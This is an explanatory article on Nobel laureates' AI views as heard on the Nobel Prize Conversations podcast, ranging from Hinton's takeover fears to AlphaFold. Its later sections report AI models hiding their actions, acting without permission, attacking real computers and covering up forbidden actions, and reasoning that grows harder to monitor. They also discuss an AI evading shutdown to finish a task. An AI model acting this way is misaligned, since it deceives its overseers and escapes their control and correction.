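# The Nobel Prize Conversations podcast and what its guests say about AI

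## The podcast, its host and its episodes on AI

*Nobel Prize Conversations* is a podcast in which Adam Smith interviews Nobel Prize laureates about their lives and work. Nobel Prize Outreach, the Nobel organisation's public communication arm, makes it with the production company Filt and in cooperation with the Fundación Ramón Areces, a Spanish research foundation. The podcast's feed had 149 episodes by September 2026.

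Artificial intelligence (AI) is a main subject of several episodes. In October 2024 the physics prize recognized work that laid the ground for modern AI, and the chemistry prize recognized work that applied computation to biological molecules. The economics prize went to three scholars of prosperity, two of whom also study how new technology affects workers and societies. These guests hold three broad views. The physics laureates, Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield, worry about systems that people may not be able to control or understand. The chemistry laureates, John Jumper, David Baker and Demis Hassabis, treat AI mainly as a tool for science. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson focus on who directs the technology and who gains from it.

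The podcast is older than this interest in AI. Its first release was a set of conversations with ten economists, including Daniel Kahneman and Esther Duflo, and Nobel Prize Outreach later added the best of an earlier series, Nobel Prize Talks. Since 2022, each season has run through spring and summer and has mainly featured the previous autumn's laureates. The 2024 laureates therefore gave their long interviews for the May to July 2025 season, and their comments on AI are now about a year and a half old.

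Smith worked in research and then in publishing before hosting the podcast. Nobel Prize Outreach's profile *Adam Smith* lists fellowships in molecular biology, neuroscience and physiology at Oxford, Harvard and Heidelberg, and research at Oxford in developmental neuroscience, the study of how nervous systems form. At Nature Publishing Group he launched the journal *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* as chief editor and then ran the group's biopharmaceutical journals. He was later journals publishing director at Informa Healthcare. He is now chief scientific officer of Nobel Prize Outreach, where he also curates a series of public meetings on science and society. By 2022 he had spoken to more than 150 laureates, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Nobel Prize Conversations season 4*. This background probably helps him discuss the brain with Hinton and proteins with Baker, but his profile lists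 no work in machine learning, economics or regulation.

### Formats and episodes

The feed contains three kinds of recording, which differ a good deal in how much a guest has time to say.

A first reactions call is a telephone interview of a few minutes, usually held just after a prize is announced, so the laureates have had little time to prepare. According to Nobel Prize Outreach's descriptions of the calls, Hinton had learned the news at around two in the morning in a Californian hotel room, and Hopfield had found it while going through his e-mails. Even so, Hinton talked about the need for research on AI safety, and Hopfield talked about how the mind works.

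In the 2025 season, a full-length episode is a conversation of roughly 35 to 45 minutes between Smith and one laureate. Six of these episodes relate to AI.

For 2026 the producers grouped the laureates by prize. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Where do ideas come from?*, for example, features the three chemistry laureates of 2025 in one episode. Karin Svensson, the podcast's producer, now also speaks on air, introducing each guest and asking Smith to explain the science between the interviews. Laureates who share an episode are not always interviewed together. In the medicine episode, transcribed in Nobel Prize Outreach's *The medical advancements that made us understand our immune system better*, Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell talk to Smith together, and Smith remarks that the podcast had never before had two close research colleagues speaking side by side. Their co-laureate Shimon Sakaguchi speaks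 to him separately. The three economists of 2025 also seem to have given separate interviews, which the editors cut together by theme.

The dates and lengths below come from Nobel Prize Outreach's episode lists for 2025 and 2026. Some podcast apps round differently and list Baker's episode at 40 minutes and Acemoglu's at 35.

| Date | Guest or title | Prize | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | Geoffrey Hinton | Physics 2024 | 39 min |
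| 28 May 2025 | David Baker | Chemistry 2024 | 39 min |
| 4 June 2025 | Daron Acemoglu | Economics 2024 | 34 min |
| 18 June 2025 | John Jumper | Chemistry 2024 | 44 min |
| 2 July 2025 | Simon Johnson | Economics 2024 | 36 min |
| 9 July 2025 | John Hopfield | Physics 2024 | 38 min |
| 29 July 2026 | "The technological drivers of progress": Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion, Peter Howitt | Economics 2025 | 1 h 2 min |
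| 19 August 2026 | "Living through the AI revolution": seven laureates | Several | 38 min |

James Robinson, who shared the economics prize with Acemoglu and Johnson, also has an episode (21 May 2025), but its published description is about books, reading and fieldwork.

The episode lists include no full-length episode with Hassabis, only a five-minute first reactions call from 9 October 2024. Nine of the eleven individual laureates of 2024 sat down with Smith for the following season; the other exception was the novelist Han Kang. Hassabis still had no full-length episode at the start of December 2026, when the newest items in Nobel Prize Outreach's feed were October calls with that year's new laureates. None of the descriptions of those calls mentions AI. His absence is notable because he co-founded DeepMind, the company behind the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, and was running it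 when he won the prize. The other 2024 guests study AI, use it or helped to invent it, but only Hassabis also decided what a leading AI company would build.

Hassabis has spoken at greater length in an official interview that is not an episode of the podcast. It runs for more than 22 minutes and appears on Nobel Prize Outreach's page *Demis Hassabis*. According to its time stamps, three questions about AI's greatest possibilities, how to make it benefit everyone and his biggest concerns fall within about three and a half minutes.

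The August 2026 bonus episode on AI is unusual because it covers a public controversy. Earlier bonus episodes were about the laureates themselves. One in 2022 dealt with what makes a laureate, and Nobel Prize Outreach's *A Time for Celebration*, from October 2025, dealt with how they celebrate. The AI episode covers the job market, medical research, threats to human existence and government regulation. Its guests are Omar Yaghi (chemistry 2025), Mary Brunkow (medicine 2025), the economists Howitt, Aghion and Mokyr (2025), and Hinton and Jumper from the 2024 laureates. It runs 38 minutes, so an equal split would give each guest less than five and a half minutes, even without narration. Only Hinton and Jumper won their prizes for work on AI. Neither Acemoglu nor Johnson takes part, so the economists' views on jobs and regulation come from the 2025 laureates, who won for explaining growth through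 innovation.

Some of the material in the August episode was probably recorded before August. In the July episode Svensson tells listeners that she and Smith are "saving some of the best AI thoughts for a special episode", which suggests that the economists' remarks in both programmes come from the same interviews. The published description of the August episode gives no recording dates for Hinton and Jumper, so they may not have been responding to that summer's news.

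### What the 2024 prizes were for

The physics prize concerned artificial neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. Hopfield and Hinton each received half the prize, for work that laid the foundations of machine learning with these networks, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*. Hopfield's network stores patterns and recovers a whole pattern from a damaged one. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Speaker's manuscript* (2024), a script for school lessons, compares it to a landscape in which every stored image is a valley. The network changes a distorted image step by step, always moving downhill, until it reaches the valley of the most similar stored image. Hinton built on this with the Boltzmann machine, which has a layer of hidden units and learns from examples what is typical of a set of data. It can then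 sort new images or produce new examples of the same kind.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Jumper and Hassabis shared in the chemistry prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Baker received his share for protein design, the reverse task of finding a sequence that will fold into a desired new shape. Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden summed up the chemistry award as the use of AI models on problems concerning proteins in *A double win for AI in this year's Noble prize*.

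Economists use "institutions" to mean the rules that govern how people in a society deal with one another, such as property law, courts and the right to vote. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson won for research on how institutions shape a country's prosperity, according to McKinsey's *2024 Nobel Prize winner Daron Acemoglu on how inclusive institutions can drive growth*. Their prize was not for work on AI. Acemoglu and Johnson's arguments about AI extend that research to a new case and need their own evidence.

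### How the interview shapes what guests say about AI

Smith's long conversations are biographical and cover AI alongside childhood, family and working habits. The published description of the May 2025 episode, Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton*, opens with Hinton's remark about human memory. It then covers his childhood and the pressure of coming from a family of successful scientists before turning to the development of AI and his fears about it. Hopfield hosted Smith at his cottage in the English village of Selborne. According to Nobel Prize Outreach's *John Hopfield*, they discussed how chemists and physicists might work together more closely, the future of AI and what Hopfield fears most about it. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Daron Acemoglu* outlines a 34-minute conversation about Acemoglu's youth in Istanbul, his thoughts on AI and his advice on choosing a research question. Baker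 talks about mentoring and about his laboratory as a "communal brain". Jumper describes AlphaFold and his path through science, according to the summary in Nobel Prize Outreach's *John Jumper*.

The economists' episode of July 2026 gives the best idea of how much of the podcast is about AI, because it has a full official transcript. Nobel Prize Outreach published the transcript as *They showed how new technology can drive sustained growth*, which differs from the episode's title in the feed. In it, Smith says that AI "can't help but come up" with almost every laureate, but the hour-long episode has only one extended exchange about AI, with Howitt, and a handful of passing remarks. The rest covers subjects such as Howitt's early retirement, the art in Aghion's Paris apartment and Mokyr's inability to take orders.

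That exchange also suggests that Smith doesn't press his guests hard. Howitt offers a hopeful reading of the history of technology and jobs, and Smith raises one doubt, that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies did. Howitt agrees and says that keeping people trained for new jobs will be a challenge for governments, business and academia. The conversation then moves to Aghion. Smith doesn't cite any figures or rival studies to challenge Howitt's reading. His approach is reasonable for a friendly conversation about a life in science, and it suits a host whose employer exists to present the laureates' work to the public, but it is a weak way to test a forecast. Anyone who wants to know how likely a laureate's fear or hope is to come true will need evidence from outside the podcast.

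The prize also leads guests to speak about subjects outside their expertise. Howitt says, "People, of course, expect that I'm an expert on everything, including AI". He adds that he does not know in detail how AI models work, and that his experience is with disruptive technologies in general. The same caution applies, to varying degrees, to most of the August 2026 line-up. Hinton and Jumper do know in detail how the models work, but this does not mean they know how AI will affect employment or politics.

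One advantage of the biographical form over a panel debate is that listeners hear where a view came from. Hinton has told Nobel Prize Outreach that his main motive was always to understand how the brain works, and a lifetime of comparing brains with machines has given him particular reasons to think that machines might overtake brains. Knowing those reasons makes it easier to judge which parts of his warning rest on his research and which are guesses about the future.

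### Transcripts and what a listener can check

The six full-length episodes of 2025 seem to have no official transcripts, only audio and a published description of a paragraph or two each. A reader can learn from a description that Hopfield talked about his fears, but has to listen to the recording to learn his reasons.

Other official recordings do have transcripts, and they are easy to mistake for the podcast episodes. Hinton is the clearest case. Smith telephoned him on 8 October 2024, and Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* contains the text of that call. On 6 December 2024, during Nobel Week, Hinton gave a separate interview in Stockholm that was not part of the podcast; its text is in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. His full-length episode followed in May 2025 and the AI episode in August 2026. A quotation from "Hinton's Nobel interview"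 could therefore come from any of these four recordings, made over almost two years in which AI changed quickly. Johnson also gave an interview in Stockholm on 6 December 2024, seven months before his episode; its text is in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Simon Johnson*.

The official transcripts need to be read with some care. The economists' episode opens with a clip of Aghion that is repeated later in the programme. In the transcript of the opening, he wants people to do research on "creative disruption", but in the later text the phrase is "creative destruction", the actual name of his theory. A more serious slip occurs in Mokyr's line "we cannot afford to keep improving technology". He goes on to argue the opposite, that climate change and ageing populations call for more technology. Either he misspoke or the transcriber left out a "not", and quoting the line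 as it stands would reverse his position.

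## Hinton and Hopfield: systems we may not control or understand

Hinton and Hopfield have different misgivings about the AI that grew out of their work. Hinton fears that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, while Hopfield worries mainly that nobody can explain how the machines do what they do. Hopfield's network is small enough to work through by hand, and it helps in understanding both arguments.

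### How a Hopfield network recalls a memory

The network is based on an idea from physics, the attractor, a state that a system keeps returning to. According to Princeton University's *Princeton’s John Hopfield receives Nobel Prize in physics* (2024), Hopfield's insight was that human memory has attractors too.

Take four units, each of which can have the value +1 or −1, and store the pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1). To store it, give every pair of units a connection whose weight is the product of their two values. Units 1 and 3 are both +1, so the weight between them is +1. Units 1 and 2 differ, so theirs is −1. The six weights are:

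| Pair of units | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Now damage the memory by flipping the last unit, which gives (+1, −1, +1, +1). The network repairs itself one unit at a time. It multiplies the value of each other unit by the weight of the connection and adds up the results. A positive total sets the unit to +1 and a negative total sets it to −1. For unit 4 the sum is:

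(−1)(+1) + (+1)(−1) + (−1)(+1) = −3

Unit 4 therefore goes back to −1, which restores the original pattern. The totals for units 1, 2 and 3 in the damaged pattern are +1, −1 and +1, the same as their current values, so those units don't change.

Hopfield described this process with a quantity that behaves like energy. It is the sum, over all six pairs of units, of the pair's weight times its two values, with the sign reversed. In the damaged pattern, the three pairs without unit 4 contribute +1 each to the sum and the three pairs with it contribute −1 each, so the energy is 0. After the repair, all six pairs contribute +1 and the energy is −6. An update of this kind can never raise the energy, which is why the network always eventually stops changing.

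The network doesn't always settle on the right pattern. The reversed pattern (−1, +1, −1, +1) produces exactly the same weights and also has an energy of −6. If three of the four units start out wrong, the network settles on the reversed pattern. If two are wrong, the outcome depends on which unit the network updates first. The result is always a complete, stable pattern, and nothing in it shows when it is wrong. Larger networks can hold several memories in one set of weights, but with too many they start to settle on blends that nobody stored.

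In his May 2025 episode, Hinton told Smith that when people remember they are "just making up a story that sounds plausible to us", according to Nobel Prize Outreach's description. The four-unit network roughly illustrates this. It rebuilds the pattern from connection strengths instead of looking up a stored copy, and a badly damaged cue leads to a wrong answer that is as firm as a right one. If people's memories work by the same kind of reconstruction, that weakens critics' argument that chatbots understand nothing because they often state plausible falsehoods.

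Hinton had been thinking about memory in this way since he was at school. In his Stockholm interview, transcribed by Nobel Prize Outreach, he recalled a friend telling him in about 1965 that memories might be spread across the brain as an image is spread across a hologram. His later Boltzmann machine added randomness to Hopfield's scheme, which lets a network climb out of a shallow valley and find a deeper one. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), the machine can "independently discover properties in data". Hinton now finds this ability hard to control.

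### Hinton's case for worry

Hinton separates the misuse of AI by people from the possibility that AI takes over. In Stockholm he listed misuses that included fake videos in elections, cyber-attacks and engineered viruses. He called it "crazy" that companies publish the weights of large models, because anyone who has them can retrain a model for harmful ends. He worried less about biased decisions. He argued that a tester can freeze a model's weights and measure its bias, whereas people behave differently when they realise they are being measured. That seems too hopeful, since freezing the weights only prevents learning, and the model can still recognise a test.

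Hinton's argument about a takeover starts from the claim that large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, understand what they say. In the October 2024 call, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's transcript, he said he hoped the prize would make him "more credible" on this point. He also raised the main objection himself, saying that linguists of Noam Chomsky's school think it "complete nonsense" to say the models understand, because the models do not process language as people do. He answered that neural networks now handle language much better than anything that school has produced.

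Hinton's reply partly misses the linguists' objection, which concerns how a model produces its sentences, because he points to how well it performs. A calculator does long division better than any child, but by a different method. A model's performance is better evidence against the cruder view, which Hinton mentioned in Stockholm, that a chatbot's output is only a statistical trick.

The question of control doesn't depend much on who is right, because a program that can break into a bank's computers is dangerous whether or not it understands money. The dispute matters more for Hinton's further claim that these systems will "be like us", and his own history is a reason for caution about that claim. He and Terry Sejnowski, who developed the Boltzmann machine with him, found its learning method so elegant that they were convinced the brain must use it, and they expected a prize in medicine.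 Hinton now counts that idea among the "crazy theories of how the brain works".

Hinton also says that machines can learn from one another faster than people can. Suppose a thousand copies of a network start with identical weights and each reads a different thousand books. Each copy works out how its weights should change, the developers' software averages the changes, and every copy then gains from a million books. People cannot merge their brains this way, so they have to pass on what they know in words. Hinton said at a University of Toronto event in December 2024 that this advantage probably makes digital intelligence "just a better form of intelligence" than the human kind, and that this was what had worried him (Kalvapalle, 2024). *The Godfather in Conversation*, an interview with the University of Toronto, also covers this advantage.

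Developers do use this mechanism whenever they train a large model on many machines at once. But it only shows that machine knowledge can grow quickly. Developers start the process and can stop it, so fast sharing doesn't by itself take away their control.

In the August 2026 AI episode, Hinton says that less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones. He adds of machines much smarter than people, "I don't think they'll put up with that", according to Nobel Prize Outreach's description. In Stockholm he had named one good exception, a baby's control over its mother, and said that evolution had to work hard to produce it.

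He had also been more guarded in Stockholm. He called people "crazy" if they were sure either that all would be well or that machines would take over. He put the chance of AI becoming smarter than people at about 50 per cent between four and 19 years from then, or from late 2028 to late 2043. The August remark is blunter, but it is a single sentence about machines "a lot smarter" than people and does not prove that he has dropped his earlier uncertainty.

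### Would smarter machines want control?

Hinton's claim about control rests on a pattern in nature that may not apply to machines. Evolution shaped animals to compete for food, safety and mates, so a clever animal has its own reasons to resist control by a less clever one. An AI system gets its aims from training, and being good at mathematics or programming doesn't give it a wish to rule. The pattern also has many exceptions among people. For example, ministers direct scientists who know far more than they do, and company boards direct engineers.

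This seems the best objection to Hinton's argument, and he has answered only part of it. In Stockholm he responded to the view that people will stay in control because they build the machines. Programmers write the procedure by which a neural network learns, he said, but the network then gets its structure from data, and nobody programs the result. Shaping its behaviour is therefore more like bringing up a child. Developers can reward and punish it, but they control it mainly through the example set by its training material, which at present includes "the diaries of serial killers".

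That reply gives good reason to doubt that developers will get exactly the behaviour they want, but it doesn't show that AI systems will have a drive for power. Hinton's case is stronger with an argument that researchers call instrumental convergence, which doesn't assume such a drive. A system that pursues almost any goal does better with more access and fewer interruptions, so it might evade an instruction to stop simply because stopping would leave its task unfinished. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI systems behave this way, because comparisons with animals can't settle it.

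Hinton's example of the baby and its mother is more hopeful than his use of it suggests. A baby can influence its mother because she is disposed to care about it. If developers could give machines a dependable disposition to care about people, a gap in intelligence would matter less. No one knows how to do this reliably, but researchers may find a way.

Other people in the field share Hinton's concern for safety but do not accept his account of the danger. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, disagreed with him on stage in Toronto about both the extent and the nature of the risks, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*.

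### Hopfield and the limits of understanding

Hopfield explained his own concern on 8 October 2024, nine months before his podcast episode came out, at a Princeton press conference that he joined by video from England. He said that a large and complex enough system may have properties that nobody could "possibly intuit" from its smallest parts, and he called such properties "new physics" (Gilpin, 2024, *PU's John Hopfield Wins Nobel in Physics*).

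This is the troubling side of the discovery that won him the prize. A Hopfield network stores a memory across all its weights. In the example above, the weight of −1 between units 1 and 2 shows only that those units differ, which is true of eight of the 16 possible patterns. All six weights together narrow the choice to the stored pattern and its reverse. It is easy to work this out by hand for four units, but a modern language model has billions of weights or more. Its developers can read them all but generally can't say why they produce a particular answer.

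Hopfield said that, as a physicist, he was "very unnerved" by something he didn't understand well enough to know its limits, according to FOX 41 Yakima's *Nobel-winning physicist ‘unnerved’ by AI technology he helped create*. He feared that some "spontaneous but unwanted thing" might lie hidden in such a system. His example was ice-nine, the invented crystal in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Its makers want it to help soldiers cross mud, but it freezes the oceans. The disaster comes from a property of the material that its makers failed to contain, not from a cleverer opponent. Hopfield also shared some of Hinton's fear and wondered aloud whether people could live peacefully beside something faster and bigger than they are.

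His remedy was to make understanding "an essential need of the field", which fits his approach to science. He told Smith the same day that to tackle questions as large as the workings of the mind, "You have to build up from the bottom", according to Nobel Prize Conversations' *First Reactions* (2024). AI companies, by contrast, have mostly built very large systems first and then tried to find out how they work.

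People do use things safely without understanding them. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts. Nobel Prize Outreach's *David Baker* (2024) describes an October 2024 call with Baker that touched on whether scientists need to understand their predictive algorithms at all. For a program with one narrow job, checking the output may be enough. Hopfield's concern applies more strongly to general systems that act on their own, because nobody can list and test everything they might do in advance.

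### Research, regulation and the Asilomar precedent

Hinton admits he has no solution. In the October 2024 call, he contrasted AI, for which he had no "simple recipe", with climate change, where everyone knows the answer is to stop burning carbon and only the political will is missing. His one concrete proposal was for governments to force the big companies to spend much more on safety research, so that a company such as OpenAI couldn't put it "on the back burner". In Toronto, he compared technology companies that resist regulation to oil companies that oppose environmental rules.

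The proposal is sensible but limited. A company gains little from doing safety research if its rivals can skip it, and a legal requirement would apply to all of them. But a company could easily meet a spending rule on paper by relabeling ordinary product testing as safety work. More money also cannot guarantee that researchers will find a method of control before they need one.

Smith then asked Hinton about a precedent, the 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California where biologists discussed recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. They had already paused some experiments voluntarily, and at the meeting they agreed on safety rules for resuming most of the work. Hinton thought it was a good model and was impressed that the scientists had reached agreement themselves. He expected AI to be "a lot harder", because it has many more practical applications than the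 techniques the biologists were trying to restrain.

Hopfield drew a similar comparison at Princeton that day. According to Princeton University's paraphrase, he said AI is where gene editing was a few decades ago, when he and other scientists helped set ethical limits on it. He was probably referring to recombinant DNA, since today's precise editing tools came much later.

Hinton gives a good reason for expecting more difficulty. Every useful application gives somebody a motive to oppose limits, and in 1975 few companies had money at stake in recombinant DNA. The biologists could also contain organisms whose dangers they didn't yet know, by requiring sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. AI developers can test a model in isolation, but they build it to work on the open internet with millions of people.

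Hinton said at the Nobel press conference that he would do the same work again in the same circumstances, but feared that it might end with systems more intelligent than people taking control, according to Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics*. In Stockholm he added that he wished he had thought about the danger sooner.

### What AI companies have found since

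Hopfield's call for understanding has had a mixed outcome. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside neural networks. The AI company Anthropic has a leading interpretability team, whose main long-term aim was to break models down into parts that people can understand and describe how the parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that the team had shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models, as Lewis Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

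Both decisions support Hopfield's view that the systems are poorly understood, even by specialists who can inspect every weight. They don't show that full understanding is impossible, because both teams also wanted results soon. Partial understanding is already useful. Anthropic's researchers have had some success translating a model's internal activity into text, and the company runs monitors based on such tools. Lindsey doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

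A model that OpenAI decided not to release gives Hinton's fear some support. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October 2026 in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's programming tool, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). It was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. It was less honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

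The case shows that a model can become more capable and less obedient at the same time. Instrumental convergence would lead a model to push past the limits of its task, although carelessness learned in training would look much the same from outside. However, OpenAI's staff found the problem and the company gave up a planned release, which is how human control should work. The cancellation is also weak evidence against Hinton's 2024 complaint about OpenAI, though one cancelled release is little guide to how much the company spends on safety research.

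Such tests work only while people can detect what a model is doing, and Lindsey reports that this is getting harder. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which people can check. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have already attacked the computers of real people and organisations and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

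## Jumper, Baker and Hassabis: AI as an instrument for science

AlphaFold, the AI system at the centre of the chemistry prize, takes a protein's sequence and predicts its shape, which a biologist can check in a laboratory. It cannot attack anyone's computer or hide what it has done. Jumper, Baker and Hassabis therefore came to their conversations with Smith with a very different experience of AI from Hinton's. They had seen it solve a problem that had held up biology for fifty years, though nobody could explain in simple terms how it did so.

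### From sequence to shape and back

Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply from DNA. Finding its shape by experiment is far harder, because they usually have to get the protein to form a crystal and then fire X-rays at it. In an interview for Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), Jumper estimated that one structure typically takes a year's work and perhaps $100,000. AlphaFold can predict a structure in five or ten minutes.

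Protein design works in the opposite direction, from a shape to a sequence that folds into it. A researcher might start with a shape that would grip a virus. According to Nobel Prize Outreach's transcript of his October 2024 call, Baker said that the folding problem had always had these two sides and that he liked seeing one prize for both. A natural sequence usually has one main shape, so a prediction is right or wrong. Many sequences can fold into the same shape, though, and a designer needs only one that works.

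AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough, starts by searching databases for related proteins in other organisms, and often finds hundreds or thousands. Evolution changes protein shapes slowly, so these relatives probably fold in much the same way. They also give clues about which parts touch, because when two amino acids sit side by side in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a matching change in the other.

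The program then works with two tables. One lines up the related sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein, or 90,000 entries for a chain of 300. A large neural network called the Evoformer repeatedly revises each table using the other, until the pair table contains good estimates of the distances. Jumper says this stage accounts for more than 90 per cent of the computing and the accuracy.

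A smaller network turns the distances into a three-dimensional shape. It starts with all the amino acids at the same point and lets each one move and turn as if unconnected to the others. This is quicker than bending a connected chain, where one twist moves everything after it. AlphaFold then feeds the result back in and repeats the process to refine it.

The developers trained AlphaFold 2 on about 140,000 protein structures that experimenters had already worked out. *Folding Into Greatness* (Mihai, 2025) explains that the model learned patterns that lead to the finished shape. AlphaFold 2 doesn't imitate the way a real protein folds.

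Earlier methods had often looked good because their makers tested them on proteins with known shapes. A contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, prevents this. Every two years its organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published. The main score, from 0 to 100, is the average of the percentages of amino acids placed within one, two, four and eight ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, roughly the size of an atom.) At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. Jumper puts its lead over the first AlphaFold at about 30 points. The organisers called the problem essentially solved for single protein chains.

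The result was "kind of a wake up call" for Baker, whose laboratory's design program, Rosetta, modelled the physics of a protein's atoms. In a Stockholm interview that was not part of the podcast, published as Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with David Baker* (2024), he said his group had since built neural-network design tools that were much more powerful than Rosetta and easier to use. He attributed AI's success with proteins to the huge set of examples available to the programs, because scientists had spent 50 or 60 years and tens of billions of dollars on finding structures. He said AI is less powerful where no such data exist.

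Jumper gives more credit to the design of the program. He cites an outside laboratory that retrained AlphaFold 2 on 1 per cent of the known structures and still got better predictions than the first AlphaFold had made. That is good evidence that clever design can make up for missing data, but even the 1 per cent consisted of careful measurements of exactly what the program had to predict. Much of biology has no comparable data, so Baker's caution seems the better guide to how quickly this success will spread.

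### Jumper's and Baker's episodes

Nobel Prize Outreach's description of Jumper's full-length episode, from June 2025, begins with his remark "I really love the notion of contributing something to physics". He had started a doctorate in physics, found little joy in it and left for a company that modelled proteins on computers. He knew no chemistry when he later began a chemistry doctorate in Chicago, and he stayed about a week ahead of the undergraduates he was teaching, according to UChicago News' *How an ‘accidental chemist’ honed his approach at UChicago*. His early research tried to simulate molecules from physical laws, but he came to doubt that piling one approximation on another could produce an exact answer. That doubt helps to explain why the system he eventually built contains so little physics.

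In the episode he recalls the 2018 CASP conference, where his team first presented AlphaFold. In a 2025 lecture at Lindau, Germany, at the annual summer meeting of laureates and young scientists, he said that first version was "far below what experimentalists needed to trust it".

The episode also covers his excitement about what AI will do for science. At a symposium in Washington, he hoped people would come to see AlphaFold as "just one of many, many" AI systems that mattered deeply for biology, according to Chemistry World's *AlphaFold developer says AI is just getting started in science*. In his first reactions call, he had spoken of a "straight line" between his team's work and people's health, according to Nobel Prize Conversations.

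His 2026 interview gives a more convincing account, in which the path from AlphaFold to new drugs seems much less direct. The hardest part of developing drugs, he said, is that "we do not know how biology works very well". He told the joke about a technician who restarts a factory by giving one nut a quarter turn and charges $10,000, mostly for knowing which nut to turn. AlphaFold can show a chemist a protein's structure in fine detail, but it gives much less help with choosing which protein to target.

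Baker's episode is mainly about people. He describes each researcher as a neuron in a "communal brain" and says others call him a "connection machine" because he puts people with related projects in touch. According to Nobel Prize Outreach, he had turned down every work trip since the prize except the one to Stockholm. GEN reported a year after the prize that his laboratory had more than 100 researchers.

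### Who asks the questions?

Hassabis expects the tools to make smaller teams possible. In his first reactions call, he said that the best scientists, paired with such tools, "will be able to do incredible things". He explained that the systems find patterns in data, but that choosing the right question or hypothesis has "all got to come from the human scientist". He limited this claim about human scientists to the foreseeable future, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's transcript.

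Baker's experience partly supports him. Baker said in Stockholm that about three times, his group had designed proteins for a problem and written to the world expert on it to suggest working together, then learned that the expert had already made proteins with the group's free software. Those experts no longer needed Baker's laboratory to design a protein. But his own group was still growing, with 22 new doctoral students in a year, so inventing the tools may need large teams even if using them does not.

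Smith also asked Hassabis whether it mattered that a private company held such a powerful system. Hassabis thought not, provided that the science was rigorous, and said that private money could pay for the computers. AlphaFold 2 supports his view, because DeepMind released its code and a free database of predictions. But ownership did make a difference with AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind published in May 2024 without the code. Academic researchers had to wait six months for the code.

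AI has also begun to help scientists decide which experiments to try. Omar Yaghi makes porous crystals that can capture carbon dioxide or draw water from dry air, and there are far too many possible crystals to try them all. *AI Is Changing Science* (Mihai, 2026), an account of that summer's Lindau meeting, reports that his students give commercial AI systems information and ask for suggestions. Many of the suggestions are obvious and some are useful. After three rounds, Yaghi said, the group had materials "three times more crystalline" than any reported before, in two weeks instead of years. This is one result from one laboratory, and the students still chose the goal and did the experiments.

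William Phillips, a 1997 physics laureate, told the same meeting that he didn't think AI would ever discover something unexpected, though he added "but who knows". His doubt already looks too strong, because in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that expert players had not foreseen, the 37th of the second game.

Yaghi and Jumper also appear with Mary Brunkow in the August 2026 AI episode. Its published description quotes only Hinton, so written accounts of the Lindau meeting, seven weeks earlier, are a better source for Yaghi's and Jumper's views that summer.

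### Does a scientist need to understand the program?

Smith put this question to Baker in the October 2024 call, saying that people had expected to solve protein folding by understanding its rules, but the solution came without them. Baker replied that for the many uses of protein structures "it doesn't really matter so much how you get there". He added that people solve problems every day with the brain, a neural network they don't understand at all, and that this causes them little anxiety.

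The comparison with the brain is weaker than it sounds, because scientists check a colleague's conclusion by asking for the reasons, looking for gaps in them and repeating the work. Trust in science has depended on being able to trace how someone reached a result, and a neural network's prediction can't be traced that way. Klara Bonneau, a young researcher who models how proteins move, raised this problem at Lindau.

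Anne L'Huillier, a 2023 physics laureate, had a different objection. Early in her career, physicists found that atoms in intense laser light gave off bursts of light at unexpectedly high frequencies. Simulations eventually reproduced the effect, but she did not count that as understanding, which for her is "an intuition and an image". The advance came with a simplified model that let physicists picture extremely short pulses of light and then make them. On this view, a program that only predicts does not provide the understanding that helps scientists decide what to do next.

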